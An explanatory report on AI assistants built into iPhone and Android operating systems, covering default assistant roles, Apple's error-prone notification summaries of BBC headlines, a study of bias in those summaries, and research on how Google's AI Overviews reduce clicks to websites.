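# AI assistants built into phone operating systems: defaults, consent and who benefits

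## Where built-in AI comes between a phone user and an app, page or message

Apple, with iOS, and Google, with Android, control the operating systems on almost all smartphones. Since 2024 both platform vendors have built generative AI, meaning models that write text and carry out requests, into those systems. An iPhone can summarize a stack of messages before its owner has read them. Some Android phones can order dinner by operating a delivery app in the background. In both cases, when a person receives, taps or asks for something, the vendor's own AI comes between them and the app, page or message involved. We call this interception. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing, since much interception is useful and some is exactly what the user asked for.

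Built-in AI often comes between a user and an app, page or message through an assistant, which is software that takes spoken or typed requests and answers them or acts on them. Apple's assistant is Siri, which the company rebuilt as Siri AI in iOS 27, the 2026 version of its phone operating system. Google's is Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known assistant from a company without its own phone platform.

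### What the platform vendor controls

To use a chatbot downloaded from an app store, a person has to unlock the phone, find and open the app, and then paste in or describe what the question is about. An assistant that comes with the operating system can skip most of those steps. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026) lists four things a useful assistant needs: a way to call it up, knowledge of what the user is doing, the ability to act in apps, and access to the phone's processing power. An assistant gets all four through the operating system. Because most people carry one phone, an assistant that works badly on that phone has no other good way to reach the phone's owner.

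Take the ways of calling it up, or invocation. A wake word such as "Hey Google" works while the display is off because a dedicated chip listens for it, and Scott Morton reports that Google has kept that chip closed to other companies. Gemini can also answer from a locked phone, unless the owner turns off a switch that Google describes on its help pages. Preinstallation matters too, in a less visible way. Android reserves certain jobs for software that ships with the phone, and the Android Open Source Project's *Android roles* puts the analysis of notifications, text and camera images among them. No downloaded app can take those jobs over, whatever its user would prefer. (In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open a list of Android features to rival assistants under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that sets duties for the largest platforms.)

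### One restaurant recommendation, intercepted four times

Suppose Maya sends Tom three messages in a row. She tells him she loved eating at a place called Olmo, warns him to avoid the terrace because it faces a main road, and sends him the local paper's review.

Tom has done nothing except receive a message from Maya. Without AI, his lock screen would show her name and the opening words of the message. With notification summaries on, it shows a line written by a model, perhaps "Recommends Olmo; shares review", which leaves out the terrace. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* describes the feature as a way to scan long or stacked notifications for key details, and users can choose which apps it covers.

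Tom opens the link, holds down a button and asks the assistant for a summary. On Android, that press makes the system collect the text on the screen and a screenshot and pass them to the assistant. According to Google's guide for developers, this happens even if the app's developer has written no code for it. The user can switch off either kind of access, and a developer can block automatic collection by marking a window as secure, but must do this separately for each window. Tom reads three sentences from the assistant instead of reading or skimming the critic's own words next to the paper's advertisements and subscription offer. The paper can still count a visit because the page loaded.

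Next Tom wants to know whether Olmo opens on Mondays and whether anywhere nearby is better. A few years ago, a search would have returned links to the restaurant's site, a map listing and review sites, and he would have picked one. On an iPhone with Siri AI, swiping down from the top of the screen opens a box called Search and Ask Siri. MacRumors describes it as a replacement for the older Spotlight search. Apple says that Siri AI can draw on information online to answer. Tom gets an AI answer, which is text written by a model and shown above the links or in place of them. He may never open any of the sites. The model also selects which competing restaurants to mention.

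Last, Tom tells the assistant to book a table for two on Friday. On Android, if the booking app's developer has offered "make a reservation" as a function that assistants can call, the assistant calls it. If not, the assistant can use screen automation, where it opens the app in a separate virtual window, reads the screens and taps through them. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes both methods and notes that Google reserved screen automation for its own services. If Tom had booked by hand, he would have seen the free times, the cancellation terms and probably a row of other restaurants that the booking service wanted to show him. The Commission expects app developers to gain users when assistants send them business, but a booking service that earns money from that row of restaurants might disagree.

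An assistant could also act unprompted. One of the Commission's examples is an assistant that suggests a restaurant while its user is chatting with a friend, and Google's Magic Cue feature already makes proactive suggestions. In an example from Google's developer guide, which dates from Android 6.0 (released in 2015), the user holds the home button, the assistant offers some actions, and choosing one opens a restaurant's app. Now the assistant can complete the task without showing the app.

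### The assistant role on Android, and how iOS differs

On Android, a setting called the assistant role determines which assistant answers when Tom holds the button. A role is a name in the system that gives particular permissions to the app that holds it. To qualify for the assistant role, an app must either be able to respond to requests for help using information about what is on the screen, or run an always-on voice service. Android keeps the holder's voice service running all the time to listen for a wake word, and lets it open on top of the lock screen if it supports that, according to Google's *VoiceInteractionService*. Google's *RoleManagerCompat* also lists access to the call log and text messages.

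Users choose which assistant holds the role in the settings for default apps, where they can also choose "None". Rivals do take the role. Android Authority found that Meta AI could hold it and then open from a long press on the power button. But holding the role does not give a rival the use of the wake-word chip or of screen automation. On Samsung's Galaxy phones, the side button has its own setting, which Samsung tells people to check after changing assistant. Phone makers such as Samsung can also label certain assistants "optimized" in the list. Google said it added this feature at one maker's request, according to Android Authority's *Android may soon recommend you use an 'optimized' voice assistant* (2025).

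Accounts differ on what a long press of the home button does. Android Authority described it opening Meta AI on phones that still show three navigation buttons, while Scott Morton writes that it leads to Google's own tools. The result most likely varies by phone and navigation setting.

Only one app can hold the role at a time, and Scott Morton thinks this matters more than it looks. The role gives an app access to Android's central store of data from the user's apps, so a rival cannot read that store alongside Gemini. Tom would have to replace Gemini to give ChatGPT the same access to his messages and calendar.

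iOS has had no equivalent. Apple's *Change the default apps on iPhone*, written for iOS 18.2, lists email, messaging, calling, call filtering, web browsing, passwords and keyboards, with no entry for an assistant. Holding the side button starts Siri. The exception is Japan, where users can assign the press to another company's voice app, and Apple's *Launching your voice-based conversational app from the side button of iPhone* limits this to people whose Apple account is registered in Japan and who are physically there. Elsewhere a rival can have a shortcut on the Action button, a separate programmable button on some iPhones, or a place inside Siri. The Siri AI app opens on Siri and lets the user switch to ChatGPT, as Mendes (2026), in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, explains. Code in iOS 27 suggests that Anthropic's Claude could appear in the same way, according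 to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026). Either way, the user comes in through Apple's assistant.

### On the phone or in the cloud

The model that summarises Maya's messages can run on Tom's phone or on a company's servers. Running it on the phone keeps the text there, works without a connection and is usually faster. It also needs a capable phone: Apple limits Siri AI to the iPhone 15 Pro and later models, and even then Siri needs an internet connection. Larger models run in the cloud, where it matters who operates the servers. According to Apple's instructions for Shortcuts, its app for building small automations, users can choose an on-device model for simple requests, Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers for complex ones, or ChatGPT, which sends the request to OpenAI. Users rarely get such an explicit choice. Voss says in a personal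 blog post, *The OS That Brought Its Own AI*, that on Pixel phones Google decides which requests stay on the device and the interface does not show the decision. Scott Morton points out that local processing suits Apple, which sells expensive hardware, while makers of cheaper phones rely on the cloud.

### Present, on by default, or impossible to remove

People who complain about AI on their phones often confuse three situations. In the first, a feature is present but switched off, as text message summaries were on the Pixel 9 until the owner turned them on, according to SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26*. In the second, a feature is the default, so it applies unless the user changes it. Gemini was the default assistant on the Pixel 10 from the day the phone went on sale, according to Voss. In the third, the user has no way to get rid of the feature.

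Siri AI falls somewhere between the first two. Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*, written during the public beta, reported that the phone asks people after the update whether they want to enable it. Those who do can later switch back with an option called Use Siri Classic. A prompt that users must answer gives them some choice, but how free that choice is depends on the wording and on how often the prompt returns.

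Removal is harder to define because the AI is built into several parts of the phone's software. Google gives steps for deleting the Gemini app but warns that this does not remove Gemini as the default assistant. Voss reports that on most phones people can only disable the app, and that the AI features inside the Pixel's phone, messages and recorder apps stay on until the owner turns each one off. On an iPhone, turning off Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features, also deletes the models from storage, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026). A vendor can also force a change by withdrawing the alternative, as Google did when it replaced Google Assistant with Gemini.

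"You can turn it off" is a fair reply to someone who says that a feature is compulsory, but a poor one to someone who objects that it came switched on. The strength of the second objection depends largely on how many people ever change a default, which US courts examined in the litigation over Google's payments for default placement.

### The case for building it in

An assistant needs access to the system to do some things well. A person who is driving or cooking can use a wake word but cannot easily use an app. Apple lists among its additions in iOS 27 automatic subtitles, fuller image descriptions for people who use its screen reader, and a feature that brings up a confirmation code from an email while the user is on the phone to an airline. The last feature would be of little use if the caller first had to paste the email into a chatbot. The Commission, which has been trying to make Google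 share its access, accepts that users find Gemini attractive because of its deep access to the system.

Privacy can also favor a built-in assistant. When data is processed on the phone, fewer companies see it. Android reserves the analysis of notifications for preinstalled services, but it bars those services from connecting directly to the internet and from sharing data with apps unless the user takes some direct action. A downloaded assistant that read every notification and sent the text to its own servers would be worse for Tom than a preinstalled one under those rules.

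These are good reasons for an operating system to have such features. They are weaker reasons for giving only the vendor's own AI access, since a rival could in principle work under the same restrictions. Much of the argument between Google and the Commission has been about whether a rival would do so and who should check.

### Whose interests differ

Tom wants a good dinner, accurate information and little effort. The platform vendor wants him to start with its assistant every time. Voss, citing the companies' financial filings, puts advertising at about three quarters of the 2025 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent, and hardware at about three quarters of Apple's, so the two gain from that habit in different ways. A phone maker can earn money by preinstalling apps and selling default positions. A model supplier, the company whose model writes the text, gains usage and perhaps fees. The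 booking service, an app developer, wants Tom to look at its screens, and the newspaper, a publisher, needs readers on its pages. The maker of a rival assistant wants the button to open its product. One company can have several of these roles. Google is a platform vendor, phone maker and model supplier, and under a partnership announced in January 2026 it also supplies a model to Apple.

Five questions, put to any case of interception, bring out where these interests collide:

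1. What did the user do? Asking an assistant to book a table is a request. Receiving a message is not.
2. What did the system do with it? It may have shortened someone's words, replaced a page, chosen between businesses or spent the user's money.
3. Did the user choose this, and could they refuse? This covers the original setting, any prompt, and whether refusing in one place leaves the feature running in another.
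4. Who received the data? Possibly nobody outside the phone, possibly the vendor, a model supplier and the company at the far end of a booking.
5. Who gained or lost money, traffic or customers? The losers are often people the user never deals with directly, such as the critic whose review Tom read in three sentences.

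## Apple's summaries of news and message notifications

Notification summaries are the simplest case of interception because the phone's owner makes no request. According to SlashGear, Apple launched the feature with iOS 18.1 in October 2024 on the iPhone 16 models, the two iPhone 15 Pro models and some iPads and Macs. Apple wanted to reduce interruptions and help people notice important alerts.

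A reviewer at Android Authority (2025), who often came back from work to a long stack of group chat messages, turned summaries on as soon as they became available. But condensing possibly dozens of messages into one sentence left out most of the context, and the reviewer could not choose what was omitted.

### The false BBC headline

Apple Intelligence reached the UK in December 2024 with iOS 18.2. Within days, an iPhone displayed a summarised BBC News alert that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom prosecutors had charged with murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, was alive in a Pennsylvania prison, and the BBC had never reported that he had shot himself. The alert also covered Syria and a police raid on the South Korean president's office, and both of those parts were accurate, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading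 shooting headline*. The mixture is arguably worse than an entirely false alert, because a reader who already knew about the raid had some reason to believe the rest.

The BBC asked Apple to fix the problem. A BBC spokesperson said that audiences had to be able to trust anything published in the BBC's name, including notifications. Apple declined to comment.

In an earlier case, on 21 November, an iPhone grouped three unrelated New York Times alerts into one, which opened with "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. A journalist at ProPublica, the US investigative outlet, drew attention to the mistake on Bluesky. The BBC could not verify the screenshot and the New York Times would not comment, so the evidence is weaker for this case, though the error is similar.

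Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, then urged Apple to remove the feature. Vincent Berthier, who runs its technology desk, said "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice", as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries*. The group also said generative AI was too immature for this purpose and "should not be allowed on the market for such uses". 9to5Mac found that statement vague because it could mean a ban on only this feature or on all generative AI.

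More errors followed on 3 January 2025. Before the darts world championship final had started, Apple's summary of one BBC alert said that Luke Littler had won the title. Another said that Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, when the story was about a Brazilian tennis player (MacRumors, *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines*, 2025).

Apple first replied publicly the following Monday. It said its AI features were in beta and an update in the coming weeks would "further clarify" when a notification was a summary. It also asked users to report any summary they found unexpected. iDrop News' *Apple Working on a ‘Fix’ for Misleading Apple Intelligence Summaries* noted that Apple had not promised to stop the misleading headlines. The Mangione alert would still have been false with a clearer label. Ten days later, Apple switched summaries off for news and entertainment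 apps in iOS 18.3, described the change as temporary, and left summaries on for all other apps, as MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reported.

### Why one line for several headlines goes wrong

The summaries come from a model that is small by current standards, with about three billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Apple compressed it to an average of 3.7 bits per parameter so that it would fit and run on a phone. For each task, the phone loads an adapter, a small extra set of parameters that specializes the model. According to Apple (2024), it tuned adapters to emails, messages and notifications because the requirements for a good summary differ for each. It trained the adapters on summaries that larger models on its servers had written, after filtering out the poor ones.

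Apple tested its adapted model on 750 responses for each type of summary. Human graders scored them on five dimensions, and a summary that was poor on any of the five counted as poor overall. Apple reports that its model did better than a comparable model, and that its summaries avoided amplifying sensitive content in over 99% of deliberately difficult test cases. On the same page, months before the BBC's complaint, Apple acknowledged that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance".

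Shortening a headline can reverse its meaning. The Netanyahu alert had to fit three unrelated stories on one line, and it reduced a report about an arrest warrant to two words, "Netanyahu arrested". The summary kept the most prominent term, "arrest", but became false because it dropped "warrant". Shortening a long article usually removes detail, but a headline has already lost its spare detail before it reaches the phone, so the next word cut is often one that the meaning depends on.

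The model also fills gaps with what is likely. TapSmart compares language models to autocomplete, trained on enough text to produce something coherent, and argues that they struggle to be factually correct when they have few words to work with. The comparison fits a compressed model summarizing a line or two of text, though it understates what large models can do. A report that a player has reached a championship final reads much like a report of a win. The Nadal error, in which a very famous name replaced a less famous one, probably has a similar cause.

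Grouping made all of this harder. Messages in a group chat are usually about the same thing, and people repeat themselves and answer each other, so a summary can drop a lot without losing much. Three alerts from one news app cover unrelated stories, so the model could only shorten each one until all three fitted.

Removing news apps from the feature did not end the errors, because summaries of other notifications can also be wrong. *Notification Summary Miscues* (2025), a March post on the blog One Foot Tsunami, describes a summary of a shipping email for a used book. The book had cost $4.27, with the cents in a style that people read easily, but the summary gave the price as $427. Another summary listed three e-bike rides when the receipt showed two. Errors like these rarely do harm, because the phone's owner knows roughly what a used book costs. Readers of breaking news usually have no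 such knowledge to check a summary against.

The BBC complained about attribution as much as accuracy. The summaries kept the news app's icon, as TapSmart noted, so the false line seemed to be the BBC's own. The only sign of Apple's involvement was a small symbol, an arrow with two lines of text, according to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*. A reader who didn't know what the symbol meant would reasonably blame the BBC.

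Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, concluded that it is irresponsible to have a model summarize headlines without human review. A newspaper would have an editor check such a summary, but human review is close to impossible on a phone because the model writes each summary on the device, for one person, moments before that person sees it. Nobody at Apple sees the mistakes unless users report them, and Apple had not disclosed how many reports it received.

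### The return in iOS 26 and the settings in iOS 27

Apple brought news summaries back in iOS 26, released in September 2025, after including them in a test version for developers that summer. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* describes a setup screen that asked whether to turn on summaries for news and entertainment apps. Anyone who agreed saw a bright red warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Ars Technica's account, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*, adds that the screen offered separate choices for news, for communication and social apps, and for everything else. Apple still labeled all of them "beta". It gave news summaries a different look from other summaries on the lock screen and said it had improved their quality.

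One conflicting report, iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone*, says news summaries turn on automatically once the owner enables Apple Intelligence. The accounts that describe the screen in detail are more convincing, but the disagreement matters because a warning shown only when someone turns on news summaries does little for a person whose summaries came on automatically.

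The warning is accurate, but it is odd in a feature meant to save time, because verifying a summary requires opening the stack and reading the original alerts. Most people presumably won't do this for most alerts, and they are least likely to check when a false summary sounds plausible.

In iOS 27, a single switch in the settings turns summaries on or off, and the owner can choose which apps they cover. Apple's current guide does not mention the red warning or the default setting. The same settings page includes Prioritize Notifications, which moves some alerts to the top of the stack. The owner can also set a mode called Reduce Interruptions, which silences alerts the phone classes as less important. Silencing may matter more to a sender than rewording, because a silenced message may wait for hours, while a badly summarized one still reaches the lock screen.

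Apple has also changed the underlying model. The third generation, which it built with Google, has a basic phone version that still has three billion parameters. The most capable devices get a version with 20 billion, of which one to four billion are active at a time. In side-by-side tests of general text, Apple's graders preferred the new basic model on 45.6% of prompts and the 2025 model on 23.3%. Apple's results for individual features cover voices and dictation, not notification summaries. *Apple Intelligence finally got smart* (Lane, 2026) calls the new lock-screen AI "genuinely capable". The post appeared on the blog of Courier, a company that sells notification software, two months before iOS 27 was due, so Lane's assessment is more an informed expectation than a test result.

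### What the AI Forensics study measured

People caught the BBC errors because anyone could look up the original headline. Only the people in a conversation can check a summary of their private messages, and Apple never withdrew those summaries. For *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the nonprofit AI Forensics built an app on Apple's Foundation Models framework, which lets outside developers use the model on the phone. The group had the model summarize texts written for the experiment and examined the results.

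For the test on ethnicity, the researchers wrote 200 fictitious news stories, each in four versions that differed in the main character's ethnicity. The model summarized every version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries. The summaries mentioned ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was White, 64% when the character was Black, and over 80% when the character was Hispanic or Asian. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* gives 86% for Hispanic characters and 89% for Asian characters. Even if every summary were accurate, a reader would learn over many alerts that someone was Asian far more often than that someone was White, although the original stories stated both equally often.

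Invented texts were a reasonable choice. *Bias in News Summarization*, a 2023 paper, explains that natural articles make it difficult to separate bias in the summary from bias already in the source. If newspapers mention ethnicity more often for some groups, faithful summaries will too. Changing only the ethnicity in an otherwise identical story rules out bias in the source as the explanation.

The largest test concerned pronouns. It used some 70,000 short scenarios, each with two people in different professions and a "he" or "she" that could refer to either. A faithful summary would keep the ambiguity. In 77% of cases the model attached the pronoun to one profession, and 67% of those attachments followed gender stereotypes, such as "she" for the nurse and "he" for the surgeon. About half of all the summaries therefore contained a stereotyped guess. The guesses closely tracked the share of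 women in US professions, according to The Decoder. Such guesses may often be right, but to the reader they look like a report of what the sender wrote.

AI Forensics also tested the model on 900 ambiguous scenarios about other traits, including age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. The model invented a connection in 15% of cases, and 72% of these connections matched a common prejudice. One scenario involved two clients, one of them gay, and one had tested positive, but it was unclear which. The summary attributed the positive result to the gay client. AI Forensics ran the same scenarios on Gemma3-1B, a Google model about a third of the size, which invented connections in 6% of cases. According to The Decoder, 59% of those matched prejudices.

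That comparison is the study's best evidence that the errors don't simply follow from using a small model. But a model that copies more of its source and condenses less will invent less, so a low score here doesn't show that Gemma3-1B writes better summaries overall.

It is much less certain how often this happened on real lock screens. AI Forensics says that its scenarios are synthetic and that real messages may be written differently. AppleInsider considers the reliance on ambiguous pronouns the biggest flaw, since everyday messages may contain far fewer of them. That seems right about the 77%, which is the rate for sentences built to be ambiguous, not for all summaries. But ambiguous pronouns are not rare between friends. If Maya texts Tom that her sister and her boss argued and she's quitting, Tom probably knows who is quitting, but a model given only the alert may get it wrong.

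Another doubt is that the study reached the model through Apple's developer framework. According to Apple, the framework gives developers direct access to the phone's general model (2025), while notification summaries use an adapter tuned for that job (2024). The adapter might reduce the bias or leave it unchanged, and the study can't show which. It also tested the models that came before iOS 27. The Decoder's headline, which said stereotypes were pushed to millions of devices, therefore claims more than the experiment showed. The study is good evidence that the underlying model had these tendencies, but weak evidence of how often iPhone owners encountered them.

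In 2024 Apple said it worked continuously to avoid "perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases". It repeated the sentence in 2026, alongside a general statement that its newest models show significant progress. AI Forensics argues that Apple's model counts as general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act, and that the model's reach could qualify it as one with systemic risk. Apple has not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and a transition period gives it two years to comply with the Act.

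### Who agreed to the rewriting

Owners could turn off summaries from the start, but at first the option was easy to miss. MacRumors reported in December 2024 that summaries were on by default, whereas the Android Authority reviewer described opting in. Both are probably right, if owners chose to turn on Apple Intelligence and summaries came with it. One reader thanked MacRumors in the comments for reporting that the feature could be turned off. The category choices in iOS 26 were a clear improvement.

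Apple does not ask senders before summarizing their notifications. When the BBC complained, publishers had no setting to keep their alerts out of the summaries, so they could only complain to Apple or stop sending alerts. A developer opt-out would give senders a say, but there is a decent argument against it. Once an alert reaches a user's phone, the user should be free to read it however they like, much as they could ask a friend to skim their mail. If apps could refuse, the first to do so might well be the shops and games whose alerts people most want condensed.

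Unlike a helpful friend, the iPhone put its own wording under the BBC's name. A friend would tell Tom "I think the BBC is saying that Mangione shot himself", and Tom would know that the mistake was the friend's. The publisher's strongest claim is that words it did not write should not appear as its own, which is a narrower demand than control over how people read. Apple could meet this demand without giving publishers a veto, by putting its own name on the summary or by showing the first original headline next to it. The different look in iOS 26 partly meets it.

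People who send messages are in a weaker position than the BBC, because a publisher can buy an iPhone and check how it summarizes its alerts. When Maya texts Tom, she doesn't know whether his phone condenses her messages, so she doesn't know to put the important part first or call him instead. Tom may never find out that a message was kinder or more urgent than its summary. A commenter at MacRumors kept summaries on because they enjoyed reading that their partner was late for work and "ate chickens instead", though it was the partner's words that the phone had changed.

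The summaries save phone owners some reading and gave Apple a feature to advertise. Petros Iosifidis, a professor of media policy at City University in London, told the BBC that he could see the pressure to reach the market first. The BBC was harmed mainly in its reputation for accuracy, though the summaries may also have replaced some visits to its site. Deborah Turness, the head of BBC News, later asked Apple and other providers to switch off AI news summaries altogether, according to heise online's *BBC warns of erroneous AI news summaries*.

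### Google's narrower version on Android

Google introduced notification summaries on its Pixel phones in late 2025, later than Apple, and was more cautious. It limited them to conversations, mainly long messages and busy group chats. These lose the least when condensed, and leaving out news meant that the summaries did not attribute invented headlines to publishers. Google had been similarly cautious with the Pixel 9, on which text message summaries were off by default.

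Apple's and Google's systems are not very different for private senders. A Pixel can summarize a friend's message in words the friend never wrote, and the friend has no more say in this than they would with an iPhone. Google avoided the dispute with publishers by not summarizing their alerts. Private senders are much less likely than publishers to discover an error in a summary, and they have no press office to complain for them.

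## AI answers in place of links and search results

Someone who searches has asked for a response, unlike someone who receives a notification summary, so the dispute is about what form the response should take. For most of Google's history, it was mainly a list of links. Now a phone often shows a written answer first, sometimes without opening a browser, and the web pages behind the answer become its references.

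### Where the answers appear

Most people see these answers in AI Overviews, which Google places above its search results. Google made them a standard part of US search in May 2024 and extended them to more than 100 countries by early 2025 (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*). Users don't have to request an overview. Google shows one when its systems rate the answer as useful and reliable enough, and it does not publish the criteria. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US searches in spring 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions, and for politically sensitive topics it was well below the overall figure. Counts based on ordinary searches are higher. The analytics firm Similarweb found overviews on 43% of US searches by mid-2026,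 up from 15% a year earlier (Liu, 2026, *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*).

An overview links to its sources, but a mobile screen may show none of them until the user taps "Show more", according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a Pew Research Center study (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). Google has no switch for turning overviews off, but users can pick the "Web" filter after each search to see only links. Some people install browser extensions that do this automatically.

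AI Mode replaces the results page with a conversation. The user chooses to enter it, gets an answer with links, and can ask follow-up questions. Users can easily refuse it as long as Google keeps the ordinary results page as the starting point.

Circle to Search lets people search for whatever is on an Android phone's screen. The user holds the home button or navigation bar and circles something, such as a shoe or a sentence, and Google's results appear over the app, sometimes with an AI Overview at the top. Users can turn the feature off in the phone's navigation settings. Google's control over the long press that opens it is part of the EU dispute about Android. In Chrome for Android, Gemini can also summarize the open page or answer questions about it, but only when the user asks.

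Siri AI, which iPhone owners can decline or swap for the older Siri, also uses the web to answer questions. When Siri reads an answer aloud, there is no link to tap, so it can at most name its sources. None of the click studies below covers Siri AI.

Tapping a link still normally opens the page itself, and a summary appears only if the reader asks for one, as Tom did with the restaurant review. The exception comes before the reader taps a link, in Google Discover, the feed of articles that Google shows on many phones before the user has typed anything. Digiday reported that the Professional Publishers Association, a UK trade body, had told the British competition regulator that AI Overviews had spread into Discover and were reducing sources there to citations. This is closer to Apple's news summaries than to search, since the user has asked no question.

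### What the answers do to clicks

The best-known figures come from the Pew study, which recorded the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software during March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and about 18% of all their searches produced an overview. They clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one.

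These figures don't show that overviews caused the difference. Google shows overviews for only some kinds of searches, and a person who asks how many ounces are in a pound may never have intended to click. The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits, but these adjustments can't capture what the person wanted. The team also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so it knew whether a query produced an overview in April but not whether the panelist had seen one in March. Misclassifying searches in this way tends to shrink the measured difference, so the true gap may have been larger.

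For an experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the US in January 2026 and had them install a Chrome extension. For one randomly chosen group, the extension left Google unchanged. For another, it removed every AI Overview for two weeks and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

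On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside sites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people when the extension hid it. Agarwal and Sen later put the loss of clicks at 39.8% and the rise in searches with no click at 34.5%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no overview, as we would expect if the overviews caused the difference. Liu cites a second randomized experiment, by Wang and colleagues, that also found a loss of about 40%.

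Only overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared, had this effect. Hiding lower ones changed nothing. But Google chooses the position, so the difference may be due to the kinds of searches that get lower overviews.

The 40% loss applies only to some searches, so the overall loss is smaller. Across all searches, in the first draft of the experiment, the normal group made 0.52 clicks per search and the group without overviews made 0.64, so overviews cut clicks by about a fifth. The overall loss grows as Google shows overviews more often. The participants were desktop users from a survey platform who relied on Chrome. On a phone, an overview pushes the first link further down a smaller screen, so the effect might be larger, but the experiment didn't test this.

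Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan looked at the matter from a website's side. They took about half a million English Wikipedia articles and compared the visits each received from search engines with the visits to the same article in German or French. English articles had many American readers, who got overviews in May 2024, while Google did not show them by default in Germany or France until 2025. By the end of 2024, English traffic had fallen 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, a loss of about 100 million visits a month. (An earlier estimate of about 15% still circulates, including in Xu and colleagues.)

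The 5% and 40% figures are compatible because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic came from the US, some of it came through other search engines, and most searches in 2024 had no overview. The weakness of the Wikipedia study is that anything else that affected English readers more than German and French ones after May 2024, such as a faster move to chatbots, would count as an effect of overviews. Agarwal and Sen make this fair objection, but their own result makes it less likely that the whole decline has some other cause.

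Some sites gain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study of Reddit, which overviews often link to, in which comments and the number of commenters rose after AI Overviews arrived. People still have to visit a site to join a discussion, though not to look up a date of birth.

ChatGPT sends people to outside sites even less often than Google does. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed the desktop browsing of US households from October 2024 to July 2025. Users visited an outside site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and with 31.1% of Google queries. Many ChatGPT sessions involve no web search, and a session isn't the same unit as a query, so these figures are a poor test of which service refers people better. They are a better guide to what publishers can expect if people's questions move from search engines to assistants.

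Whether people are moving from conventional search to AI is less clear. Households that started using ChatGPT searched Google, Bing and Yahoo slightly more at first, but about 39% less by weeks 20 to 30. Those households chose when to start, though, so a change in their needs may explain some of the drop. Households had no say in the timing when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account on 5 February 2025. Shi and colleagues found no detectable overall change in conventional searching among the ChatGPT users who gained access that day. Searches fell by about 36% among those who had searched little before, but did not fall among heavier searchers.

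Publishers' own numbers are more alarming but harder to interpret. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The first two of those three years came before AI Overviews. The Planet D, a travel blog often cited as an example of the harm, lost half its traffic according to UCLA Anderson Review and 90% according to Xu and colleagues. AllMind AI's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted*, an investor feed's digest of data from the analytics firm Chartbeat, reports that Google search referrals to publishers fell 34% in a year, with small publishers losing 60% and large ones 22%. Publishers' total traffic fell only 6% over the same period. I would put much more weight on the experiments than on these totals when estimating the size of the effect, but the totals suggest that small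 sites suffer most.

### Whether users are better off

The loss of visits could be justified if people found what they wanted faster. After the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked participants to rate their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Both groups gave ratings of about 4 out of 5, with no meaningful difference between them. So people didn't miss the overviews, and most didn't notice they were gone.

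The survey ratings are decent evidence against large benefits but weak evidence against small ones. The survey didn't time anyone, and a person could save ten seconds on every third search and still give Google the same rating out of five. People who were older or more comfortable with AI tools reduced their clicks more when they saw overviews, which suggests that some of them were getting what they needed.

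A third group in the experiment had every search sent to AI Mode. They clicked through to other sites only 0.36 times per search and rated their experience at around 3 out of 5. Many uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so the ratings come from the more tolerant participants. But the extension sent them to a chatbot even when they only wanted a website's home page, and someone who chooses AI Mode for a complicated question may like it much better.

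*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports more favorable results from an experiment that The Washington Post ran on its own site search in October and early November 2024. Of 37,561 readers, 10,922 saw an AI answer above the ordinary results, with citations to up to five articles. The study concludes that the answers made readers' collective attention more diverse and increased their consumption of shared information. All the cited articles belonged to the newspaper, so the answers did not take readers from other publishers. The share of readers who got an AI answer varied from day to day in the weeks around a presidential election, so the result depends on the study's adjustments for when each reader arrived.

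In *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), Aral, Li and Zuo describe experiments that suggest the opposite. People who used an AI model that "speaks with one voice" asked for and read a narrower set of views than people who used a conventional results page, and an opinionated tone tended to reinforce what they already thought. Both findings can be true, because each person may see fewer views while readers as a group spread their attention over more articles. The findings may also differ because a newspaper's archive is much more uniform than the web.

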